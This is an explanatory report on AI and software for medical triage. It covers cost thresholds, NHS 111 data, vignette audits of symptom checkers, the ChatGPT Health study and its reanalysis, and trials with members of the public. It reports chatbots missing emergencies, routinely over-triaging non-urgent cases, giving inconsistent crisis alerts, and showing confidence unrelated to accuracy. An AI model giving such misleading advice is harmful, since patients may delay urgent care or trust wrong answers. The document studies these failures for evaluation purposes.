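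Smaller, older models do worse. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four of them classify 768 women's risk of diabetes under 11 cost ratios, which set how bad a missed case was relative to a false alarm. They worded each ratio in three ways. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording gave answers that moved in the right direction both when misses counted for more and when false alarms did. The two larger models passed this test with the original wording but failed it with both paraphrases. An auditor should therefore test several wordings of any instruction about how cautious to be.

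A safer design has the model produce a probability and applies the threshold outside the model. Even then, 0.5% may be the wrong threshold. Most of the models Yamin and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated, so among cases rated at 10%, for example, the proportion of real emergencies could be well above or below one in ten. They suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and agree on a cost ratio. The operator can then choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on that sample, and repeat the exercise periodically.

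### What over-triage costs

Under Setting A, the hospital receives about 15 people who did not need to come for every one who did. Much of the harm falls on other patients. If someone with sepsis waits an extra hour behind people who did not need to be there, over-triage has delayed urgent care, but auditors will not find the cause by reviewing that patient's own triage.

A small change in how often a national service sends callers to urgent care can affect many people. NHS England (2026) reports that NHS 111 directed 15.0% of triaged calls to an emergency treatment centre in June 2026, up from 14.0% a year earlier. At last year's call volumes, one percentage point is roughly 15,000 people a month. The service may have become more cautious, or the callers may have been sicker. The numbers could be far larger in a pandemic. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected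 COVID-19* cites a British planning estimate of around 750,000 extra emergency attendances in a pandemic of influenza or a similar disease, mostly by people who would not need a hospital bed.

Unnecessary visits also cost money. An American with a high deductible might face a large bill for the tests and so could reasonably set C_over higher than the woman in England would.

False alarms may also teach people to ignore real ones. In *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021) linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2013 and 2017 to hospital records. About 31% of callers told to go to an emergency department did not attend a major one within 48 hours. Of those who did, about 16% were admitted to hospital, and a similar share needed no care that required a major department. Staff also have doubts. One nurse interviewed for *Emergency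 department staff views of NHS 111 First* said she "would never just trust that 111 paperwork". These findings are evidence of distrust, but neither study shows that earlier false alarms caused it.

### Why NHS 111 leans towards caution

*An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains that NHS Pathways continues asking questions until it reaches a condition that the caller's answers cannot safely exclude. That condition determines the level of care. Callers are therefore directed to less urgent care only if their answers rule out the more dangerous conditions, which is difficult to do by telephone. Shaw and colleagues describe the resulting over-triage as a precaution to manage clinical risk.

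The threshold formula shows how much reassurance a call must provide. Suppose the woman's risk of a heart attack is 2% before the first question, as in the earlier example, and the service considers one missed heart attack as bad as 200 unnecessary visits. The threshold is then 0.5%, and her risk starts at four times that. For the service to keep her at home safely, her answers must be about four times as common in women without a heart attack as in women with one. An electrocardiogram and a blood test might provide that much reassurance, but a call handler can't do either.

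More information can reduce both kinds of error, which moving the threshold cannot do. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) compared calls about children that involved a clinician with calls handled only by a non-clinical adviser. Non-clinical advisers recommended care at home in 0.9% of the calls they handled alone, compared with 31% when a clinician took part. Yet the children for whom clinicians recommended care at home were no more likely to need admission if they went to an emergency department anyway, and were less likely to enter hospital by another route within a week. This suggests that clinicians were better at identifying well children, rather than simply taking more risks. But the calls were not assigned at random, so part of the difference may be due to which calls reached a clinician, and the data end in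 2017.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that a language model should lower its threshold for escalation when the patient's history is incomplete. Strictly, missing information changes the probability of an emergency but not the threshold, which depends only on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. The advice still makes sense in practice, because if the woman has not mentioned that she is sweating and the software assumes she isn't, its estimate will be too low. Lowering the threshold compensates for the low estimate, but asking her about sweating would be better, provided the question doesn't delay an ambulance she clearly needs.

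### When the threshold moves with the number of appointments

Some services decide who counts as urgent by how many appointments are free. For example, a practice might have 30 same-day appointments and software that ranks requests by the probability that the patient needs one. On a quiet Wednesday the thirtieth patient on the list has a probability of 1%, and on a busy Monday, 4%. A patient with a probability of 2% would therefore get an appointment on Wednesday but not on Monday. The practice has treated missing one patient who needs an appointment as equivalent to giving 99 unnecessary appointments on Wednesday but only 24 on Monday, probably without anyone noticing.

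If the software then labels Monday's patient "routine", it does more lasting damage. The records will show 30 urgent patients and 30 appointments every day, so managers will see no shortage. A classifier trained on those records will learn to label similar patients routine. And if he comes to harm, an investigator won't be able to tell whether the software misjudged his risk or the practice had no room for him, and so whether the practice needs better software or another doctor.

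The practice should therefore record clinical need and available appointments separately. The first entry should be the disposition, including its time frame, which the software should set before it checks available appointments. The second should be the appointment the patient was offered, and the third should name whoever accepted any gap between the two. On a Monday, "Needs to be seen today; offered Thursday" is uncomfortable to read, but it lets someone ring the patient that afternoon and lets the auditor count how often such gaps occur.

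Capacity can still be a legitimate reason to change the threshold. An unnecessary visit does more harm in a crowded department because it delays more people, so C_over is higher there. If crowding doubles C_over, a ratio of 200 falls to 100 and the threshold rises from about 0.5% to 1%. The auditor can also use the formula to check whether a change is proportionate. Moving from Wednesday's cut-off to Monday's makes sense only if an unnecessary appointment does about four times as much harm on Monday, and the practice should be able to explain why it would.

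### Whether such different harms belong on one scale

Many people will object to the whole calculation. They might say that a death and a wasted evening are different kinds of harm, and that no number of wasted evenings adds up to a death. The two harms also fall on different people, so the person who dies at home does not benefit from 65 others being spared a trip.

The usual reply is that every threshold already implies a ratio of missed emergencies to visits avoided. Someone who would accept no missed emergencies, however many visits that required, would have to send all 10,000 people to hospital, where crowding would endanger some of them. Any less cautious policy misses some emergencies in exchange for fewer visits, even if nobody has written down the ratio. Liu and colleagues make the same point about language models, whose recommendations reflect a default trade-off even when nobody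 has specified one.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone chose the ratio or that the ratio is fair. A chatbot's default may be an unintended result of its training. A single ratio for every emergency is also crude, since missing a stroke does far more harm than missing a broken wrist, and a service can reasonably set separate thresholds for different symptoms. The reply also leaves open whose values should count. Yamin and colleagues note that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public payer may all reasonably want different trade-offs. A system that only advises could tell the woman her risk and let her decide, while one that controls access to care imposes a ratio somebody else chose.

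People can disagree about the exact ratio and still agree on a setting. Vickers and colleagues recommend testing a range of values that sensible people might hold, such as thresholds from 5% to 20% for a prostate biopsy. In the example of 10,000 contacts, suppose that the least cautious member of a panel of patients and clinicians would accept 80 unnecessary visits to avoid one miss, and the most cautious would accept 500. At any ratio between about 65 and 686, Setting A does better than Setting B, sending everyone or sending no one, so all of them should choose it. If the least cautious member would accept only 30, the panel's disagreement about values affects the choice of setting, and the auditor should expect to find a record of who settled it and why.

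## Testing accuracy on written cases

To compare two thresholds, an auditor needs the sensitivity and specificity of each. These figures often come from vignettes, written patient cases with an answer that clinicians agreed on beforehand. Vignettes are cheap, the tester can repeat them after every software update, and no patient is harmed if the software gets one wrong. They also let the tester include emergencies that a small practice might see once in several years. But how the cases are written, which answers are counted as right and how the replies are marked can each change the result as much as changing the software would.

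### How to build a vignette test

A tester who turns the woman with the tight chest into a vignette must decide whether she mentions that she is sweating or the software has to ask. The tester must also decide whether to include a heart tracing, which the patient could not get at home on a Sunday night. In textbook cases, such details usually favour the software, because textbooks describe diseases in their most recognisable form.

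Clinicians then choose the right disposition for the case, which becomes its reference label. Each should decide alone before they compare answers, and the tester should publish how often they agreed. The usual measure is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A high kappa shows that the clinicians applied the same standard, but not that the standard was right, because doctors who have just read the same guideline will tend to agree with it even if it is wrong.

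When doctors can reasonably defend two dispositions for a case, the label should be a range. But ranges can make a test too easy. If "emergency department now" and "a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" both count as correct, software that never sends anyone to hospital can still get full marks. Some testers drop disputed cases instead. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, began with 228 candidate questions about respiratory illness and kept 150. The discarded questions included any for which their panel could not settle on a stable standard. Dropping disputed cases makes the marking more reliable, but it probably also removes cases that are hard for software.

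The tester must also choose the form of the answer. A letter from A to D is easy to mark, but it rules out replies a patient might get, such as a question. Free text is closer to real use, but someone has to code each reply, as Hua and colleagues did.

Conditional advice is the hardest to score. The appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis* gives an example from an early version of ChatGPT. A woman with asthma wrote that she was increasingly short of breath and that her inhaler wasn't helping much. The reply was to seek emergency care if she had difficulty breathing, and otherwise to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. The markers gave it full credit because she did have difficulty breathing. A stricter marker could object that she had to work out for herself that the emergency advice applied to her.

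### Symptom-checker audits since 2015

In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) tested the software on 45 vignettes from medical textbooks and similar sources: 15 emergencies, 15 cases that needed a doctor less urgently, and 15 suitable for self-care. Two physicians labelled each case separately and then discussed their disagreements, and an unrelated researcher typed the cases into the software. Most later studies have followed the same procedure, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*.

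The results were poor. The apps triaged 57% of cases correctly and named the right diagnosis first in 34%, according to *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, which revisited the audit five years later and describes the software of the time as rather risk averse. When the same group tested doctors, they named the right diagnosis first in 72% of cases, according to the systematic review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*. Later audits changed some details of the method. For example, Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, ran 50 vignettes and judged the safety of the advice against national guidelines.

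Researchers added chatbots to these comparisons after ChatGPT was released. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* used the cases of 37 real emergency department patients. ChatGPT 4.0 agreed with the doctors in 76% of cases and the symptom checker Ada in 62%, but ChatGPT 4.0 also gave unsafe advice more often, in 22% of cases compared with Ada's 14%. The difference in unsafe advice is only three patients, so it is weak evidence about the two products, but a buyer who compared them only on agreement would have missed it. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice in 41% of cases and was never too cautious.

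### ChatGPT Health on 60 vignettes

The figure of 51.6% missed emergencies comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs, for a total of 60 vignettes.

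They then varied four other details. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. Some patients mentioned another person's opinion of their symptoms, and some mentioned an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance or a lack of transport. The combinations gave 16 variants of each vignette, or 960 prompts. The team entered each prompt in a new conversation on the ChatGPT Health website between 9 and 11 January 2026, the week the product was first released.

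The prompt instructed the chatbot to give a short explanation, a confidence score and one letter: A to monitor at home, B to see a doctor in the next few weeks, C to see one within 24 to 48 hours, or D to go to the emergency department now. The chatbot was to use only the information in the message, and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

Ramaswamy compiled guidelines for every case, and then Ramaswamy and two co-authors assigned the labels separately, with a kappa of 0.90. They gave half the vignettes a single label and the other half a range of two neighbouring levels. These are the results for the half with a single label:

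| Reference label | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency and badly on the most and least urgent ones. Its errors with non-urgent patients were much less serious than its errors with the most urgent. It sent none of the non-urgent patients to an emergency department, and mostly recommended an appointment one level too soon.

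Some of the over-triage is also debatable. Of the 83 over-triaged responses, 31 were about a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and many people would welcome advice to see a doctor about that. Another case was a 24-year-old with a sore throat. When the message included a negative strep test, ChatGPT Health always recommended staying at home. Without the test result, it usually advised seeing a doctor, partly to check for strep. This was marked as an error because both versions had the same label. Across all the non-urgent cases, over-triage was 34% with test results and 95% without them. Patients at home rarely have test results, so the 95% figure is closer to their situation, but the labels behind it are less convincing.

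Test results did not help with emergencies. Under-triage was 56% with them and 47% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

On the vignettes where a range of urgency levels was acceptable, 96% of ChatGPT Health's answers fell within the range, and only 3 of 480 were less urgent than the range allowed. But when both C and D were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent of the two 73% of the time.

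In these borderline cases, another person's opinion, such as a friend telling the patient that it was nothing serious, changed some of the answers. The share that departed from the usual answer for that case rose from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw share rose fourfold, so the ratio doesn't mean that a comment made a change nearly twelve times as likely. The raw odds ratio is about 4.5. The reported ratio is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same case, which gives a larger ratio when some cases are much easier to sway than others.

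The abstract attributes the effect to family and friends who played symptoms down, but some of the comments were false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 changes that followed a comment stayed within the acceptable range. In the urgent and emergency cases with a single label, under-triage was 13% with a comment and 18% without one. The experiment therefore shows that a comment can change the recommendation in a borderline case, but it gives little reason to think that a dismissive relative makes ChatGPT Health miss a clear emergency.

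Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect. The race result is only weakly reassuring, because the data are consistent with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more. The confidence scores were little help in identifying wrong answers. They averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared answers to the same case, according to the *Peer Review File* published with the paper.

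### The suicide-crisis alerts

ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline, when a user may be at risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven scenarios, each in two versions, using 224 prompts in total. It appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions. In one scenario, a 27-year-old patient had thought about a specific method of suicide. The banner appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms, but never when it also included normal blood results, which are irrelevant to the risk of suicide.

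Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the announcement from the researchers' institution, goes further and quotes a senior author who calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for an inversion is thin. The alert appeared in 17% of responses to patients who had a method in mind and 20% of responses to those who did not, and a single scenario produced 23 of the 25 alerts in the second group. The researchers told the journal's reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the alerts and clinical severity. The inconsistency is still well documented, and it is serious because a normal blood count could switch off a crisis alert.

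### OpenAI's response

According to Pulse, OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect typical use of ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model. Healthcare Brew (2026) also mentions the company's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment, which is little help to someone who has just asked whether to go to hospital.

The point about updates is fair, and it applies to good results as much as bad ones. The point about typical use is also fair, since few patients ask for a letter from A to D, but typical use isn't necessarily safer. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect it to be less safe because real patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, as Bean and colleagues found in a trial with members of the public. OpenAI has the real conversations and could do more than anyone to establish how safe typical use is.

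### What the 52% consists of

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the headline figure back through the released data. The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 come from four vignettes. Those four cover only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows how the misses were distributed:

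| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The under-triage rate would have been 88% if the researchers had used only the asthma case, and 16% if they had used only the diabetes case. Later in January they tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department all 128 times. Pooling all six conditions gives an under-triage rate of 17%. None of these numbers is the true rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because the researchers didn't choose the conditions to match the emergencies that people bring to it.

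The large number of responses doesn't help much. If the 64 had been separate emergencies, the margin of error would have been about 12 percentage points either way. But 16 near-copies of one case mostly test the same thing 16 times. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its output.

The asthma result still deserves attention. The patient was a 36-year-old who had wheezed for 12 hours and used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the fuller version, his oxygen was slightly low and his carbon dioxide slightly raised. ChatGPT Health's explanation described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. Waiting until he lost that ability would delay his care too long.

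Whether this counts as a missed emergency depends on how the case is labeled. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite American and British asthma guidelines and write that no experienced clinician would delay. The physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not share the view that only the emergency department was acceptable. Semigran's group had included a broadly similar asthma case among its 15 emergencies, so the emergency label has outside support.

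Doctors also judge the urgency of other conditions differently. Semigran's group counted a painful, swollen leg after a hospital stay, probably a blood clot, as an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours for a swollen calf after a long flight. The two patients are not identical, but a chatbot that gave both the same advice could pass one test and fail the other.

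### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested how much the wording of the prompt and the form of the answer matter. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes, in which the patient is a white man who mentions no outside opinion and no obstacle to care. They used both the original prompt and a rewrite in a patient's own words that kept all the facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Two language models marked the free-text answers.

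| Wording and answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the first format and the third. The diabetes case that gave only symptoms shows why. When the six models had to answer with a letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. In free text, they typically told the patient to check his blood sugar and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't measure them. The two markers had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. One counted only 3 of the 12 answers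 as emergency advice, and the other counted 6.

The scale causes part of the problem, because it has nothing between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". The markers put advice to be seen today in the less urgent category, and every free-text miss on the four emergency vignettes was of this kind. But the advice may also have become less urgent. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in the marking. A patient who reads "go if your ketones are high" and has no meter also needs to notice the second half of the sentence.

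The 17% figure from Fraile Navarro and colleagues does not show that the 52% figure for ChatGPT Health is wrong, because they tested other models, through a developer interface, on one variant of each vignette instead of 16. The released data show that, on those same basic variants, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies and was right on 80.0% of the 60 vignettes, close to the six models' average of 81.8%. Four emergencies with one answer each are too few to rank ChatGPT Health against those models on under-triage.

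The format of a prompt can raise or lower a model's measured accuracy. An earlier version of the paper made the stronger claim that natural conversation improves performance. It tested five models on 17 new scenarios, drafted by language models under a physician's direction, and they scored 70.1% with natural messages and 63.6% with exam-style prompts. In an asthma case, three of the models chose emergency care in at most a quarter of runs when they had to answer with a letter, but in every run when they could write freely. On the original 60 vignettes, natural messages lowered accuracy instead, and the current version withdraws the claim as a general finding.

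The symptoms-only asthma case was the exception. The models mostly failed to send that patient to the emergency department, whatever the format, and ChatGPT Health did no better. Because this result held across formats, it is stronger evidence of how models behave, though the label is still in doubt.

All four formats also end after a single message. About 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% asked a question that went unanswered. Tests that reveal a case in stages, such as CARE-BENCH, can assess how a system responds after the first message.

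The instructions given to a model also affect its results. In another trial, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must see the patient. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant was right on 90.0% of the vignettes and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 66.7%. The trial ran each model only once, so the exact figures are unreliable, but an operator who rewrites the system prompt should assume that the old test results no longer apply.

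### Newer models and more emergencies

Xiao and colleagues avoided several of these problems. Their 150 respiratory questions include 50 different questions from patients who need an ambulance or an emergency department immediately. The panel set the acceptable range of answers before any model received a question. In July 2026 the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 each question twice, and two respiratory physicians marked the free-text replies without knowing which model produced them.

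On the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%. With 50 separate questions, an observed rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The 8% may also understate ChatGPT-5.5's errors, because only 84% of its answers gave an acceptable level of urgency, and the remaining 8% were neither acceptable nor under-triage. Those answers can't have been too urgent if the patient needed an ambulance, so a buyer should ask what they said.

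When asked the same questions twice, ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94% of them, Gemini to 89% and Grok to 85%. Consistency matters because a patient asks once and acts on the answer they get.

These rates are much lower than 52%, but they don't show that chatbots improved between January and July. The questions, the marking and the products were all different.

### What a triage protocol adds to a model

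Many telephone nurses work from written protocols, as NHS 111 call handlers do with NHS Pathways. Software can combine such a protocol with a language model's ability to read, so the model doesn't have to decide urgency by itself. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built such a system around 314 commercial guidelines for adult telephone triage.

The software reads the nurse's note, shortlists the 50 guidelines whose titles match it most closely, and has the model pick one. The model then answers each of the guideline's questions yes or no. The questions are ordered from the most urgent disposition to the least, and the first "yes" determines the outcome. For the woman with the tight chest, a reviewer could see which answer led the system to send her to hospital or keep her at home.

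On 50 written scenarios, this system chose the right disposition 98% of the time. Two earlier published methods, which rely on the model's own medical knowledge, scored 70% and 58% when Janiszewski and colleagues ran them on the same model, GPT-5.2. On another 566 scenarios, the system scored 95% and the model alone scored 47%. Over-triage fell from 44% to 2% and under-triage from 10% to 4%. Most of the gain came from giving the model the right guideline, since pasting its text into the prompt was enough to reach 90%. The full system was also more consistent, getting the broad level of urgency right in all ten runs for 47 of the 50 scenarios, compared with 28 for the model alone.

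But the scenarios came from the company that wrote the guidelines. Its staff built each one to test a specific question in a guideline, and the label is whatever that guideline recommends. The 98% therefore measures how closely the software follows the guidelines. If a guideline recommends home care for some patients who should be in hospital, software that gives the same recommendation will be scored as correct.

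The model on its own also had to guess fine distinctions specific to the guideline, such as whether a patient should see a doctor within 4 hours or within 24. When it had to choose among only five broad levels of urgency, its accuracy on the larger set rose from 47% to 67%. The nurses who validated the 50 scenarios chose the right disposition 94.4% of the time, so the 98% is not evidence that the software is better than a nurse at anything except following this guideline.

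Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and also tested the system on cases from elsewhere. Accuracy fell to 41% on one outside set, where over half of the errors were cases in which the system reached no disposition. It fell to 58% on 37 of Semigran's vignettes, about the same as the 2015 symptom checkers averaged on all 45.

Clinical experts thought many of these vignettes gave too little detail to triage without asking a further question, which the system can't do. It treats anything the note leaves out as absent. That may be tolerable when a trained nurse has written a thorough note, but it would be dangerous if patients typed the notes themselves. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that asks for missing facts or passes the case to a nurse.

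### A checklist for reading a vignette result

A buyer can put the following questions to any supplier who quotes an accuracy figure.

- How many different emergencies did the test include? Count patients and conditions, not responses. If software misses a share m of emergencies, its chance of catching all n in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. Software that misses half of them will still get a perfect score on four cases about once in 16 attempts. A perfect score on 50 cases is reasonable evidence that the miss rate is below about 6%, and getting that limit down to 1% takes about 300. Even this assumes that the test cases resemble the emergencies that patients will bring.

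- Who chose the labels, and how often did they agree before discussing them? Two of the buyer's own clinicians can label 20 of the cases without seeing the official answers. If they disagree with many of the labels, the score says little about how the software would do by local standards. They should look hardest at cases where the tester removed information and kept the label.

- How much does the result change with the format? Ask for the same cases in patients' own words, with both free-text and fixed answers, and for the rule on marking conditional advice. If changing the format moves under-triage by 20 points, a 5-point lead over a competitor means nothing.

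- In which direction are the errors, and how large are they? The supplier should provide a table with the reference labels down the side and the software's dispositions across the top. Telling a patient with a heart attack to see a doctor tomorrow is bad, and telling her to take an antacid is worse, but a single under-triage rate counts them equally.

- Where did the cases come from? If the supplier or the author of its protocol wrote them, ask for results on somebody else's. If they have been on the internet for years with the answers attached, as Semigran's have, a language model may have met them in training, and the buyer should have a few new ones written.

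## Testing with patients using the system

In a vignette test, the tester supplies all the relevant facts and an expert reads the reply. On Sunday night, the woman with the tight chest has to describe her symptoms and interpret the reply herself. She may write that she has had bad indigestion since supper and leave out the sweating, because the room is warm. The chatbot may not ask about it. If the reply then lists indigestion, a strained muscle and a heart attack, she may settle on indigestion because she already believed it. She may therefore stay at home, even though the same software would have sent her to hospital if she had given it a full description.

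Doctors take a history to find out what patients haven't mentioned. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history agreed with their final diagnosis. Someone who opens a chatbot has no referral letter, so a lot depends on whether the software asks about their history.

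### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy is lost when a person uses the software. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

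Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each played the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers assigned them at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each group produced 600 responses, each giving a disposition and the conditions the participant had considered. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked them the same questions directly.

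| | Relevant condition, model alone | Right disposition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in chats with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

On their own, the three models named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases. Participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose dispositions about equally well, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, that would correspond to about 47% of the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate the urgency of the case.

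Disposition matters more for triage than the more widely noticed drop from 94.9% to under 34.5%, and the gap in disposition is much smaller. The models alone chose the right disposition only 56.3% of the time, so even if every participant had described the case perfectly and followed the advice exactly, more than four in ten would have ended up with the wrong level of care.

The trial also gives limited support to a later warning from Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. Her warning appears in the announcement from the Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences. Asking a chatbot can be dangerous, but participants who did so chose dispositions no worse than those who searched the web. The more useful finding for a buyer may be that GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots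 for medical purposes, although they had done no better.

### Where the right answers got lost

In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with about 95% when they had the full text. Participants included one in their final answer less than 35% of the time, so more than half of the total drop occurred between the models' replies and the participants' final answers.

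Participants had trouble picking out the correct conditions from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several others mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which made a different answer less likely. One participant deliberately withheld facts to test the chatbot.

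The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, they focused on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot told a British user to call part of an American phone number and also recommended the Australian emergency line.

In the most worrying example, which involves the bleed around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but the model had some basis for treating the two differently, because only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of such a bleed. A doctor would still have asked the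 first participant how the headache began before suggesting a dark room, and would have worried about the stiff neck in any case.

Participants also judged replies by their tone. One explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Apparent confidence is a poor guide if other systems are like ChatGPT Health, whose confidence scores were nearly identical for right and wrong answers.

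Recruiting people is slow, so suppliers may offer results from simulated patients instead. Bean and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o play the patients. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, and for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they were either always right or always wrong. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only 2 or 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no relationship to real people's scores.

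The trial also has limits. Its participants were not ill or frightened, and they had to find their symptoms in a text. A patient with real chest pain knows where it hurts but may be too scared to type much. Each group gave 600 responses, but these covered only ten cases, all fairly common conditions. The funders, who included the recruitment company Prolific, had no role in the design or analysis.

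### A supervised chatbot at a Boston clinic

The three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical questions but leave open whether their users would make better choices. A system that interviews patients properly might reduce the first loss, and evaluators can test directly whether a system does this. For example, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* compares how models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude perform with and without a short instruction about a patient's entry to care. Its measures include whether the model asks key questions before advising and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

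*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, The Lancet, October 2026) tested a later model with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. The model, AMIE, is a Google system built on Gemini 2.5. It chooses its questions based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing, then summarises the history for the patient to correct before presenting possible diagnoses. Halfway through the trial, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the lighter Flash version because replies were slow, so the results come from two models.

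One hundred patients completed a chat with the AI up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 of them attended the appointment. A doctor watched every chat live through screen sharing. The doctor had to stop the chat if the patient or others were at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. No chat met any of these conditions. After each chat, the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

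This is encouraging, but 100 chats without a stop could still hide a problem that affects up to about 3% of conversations.

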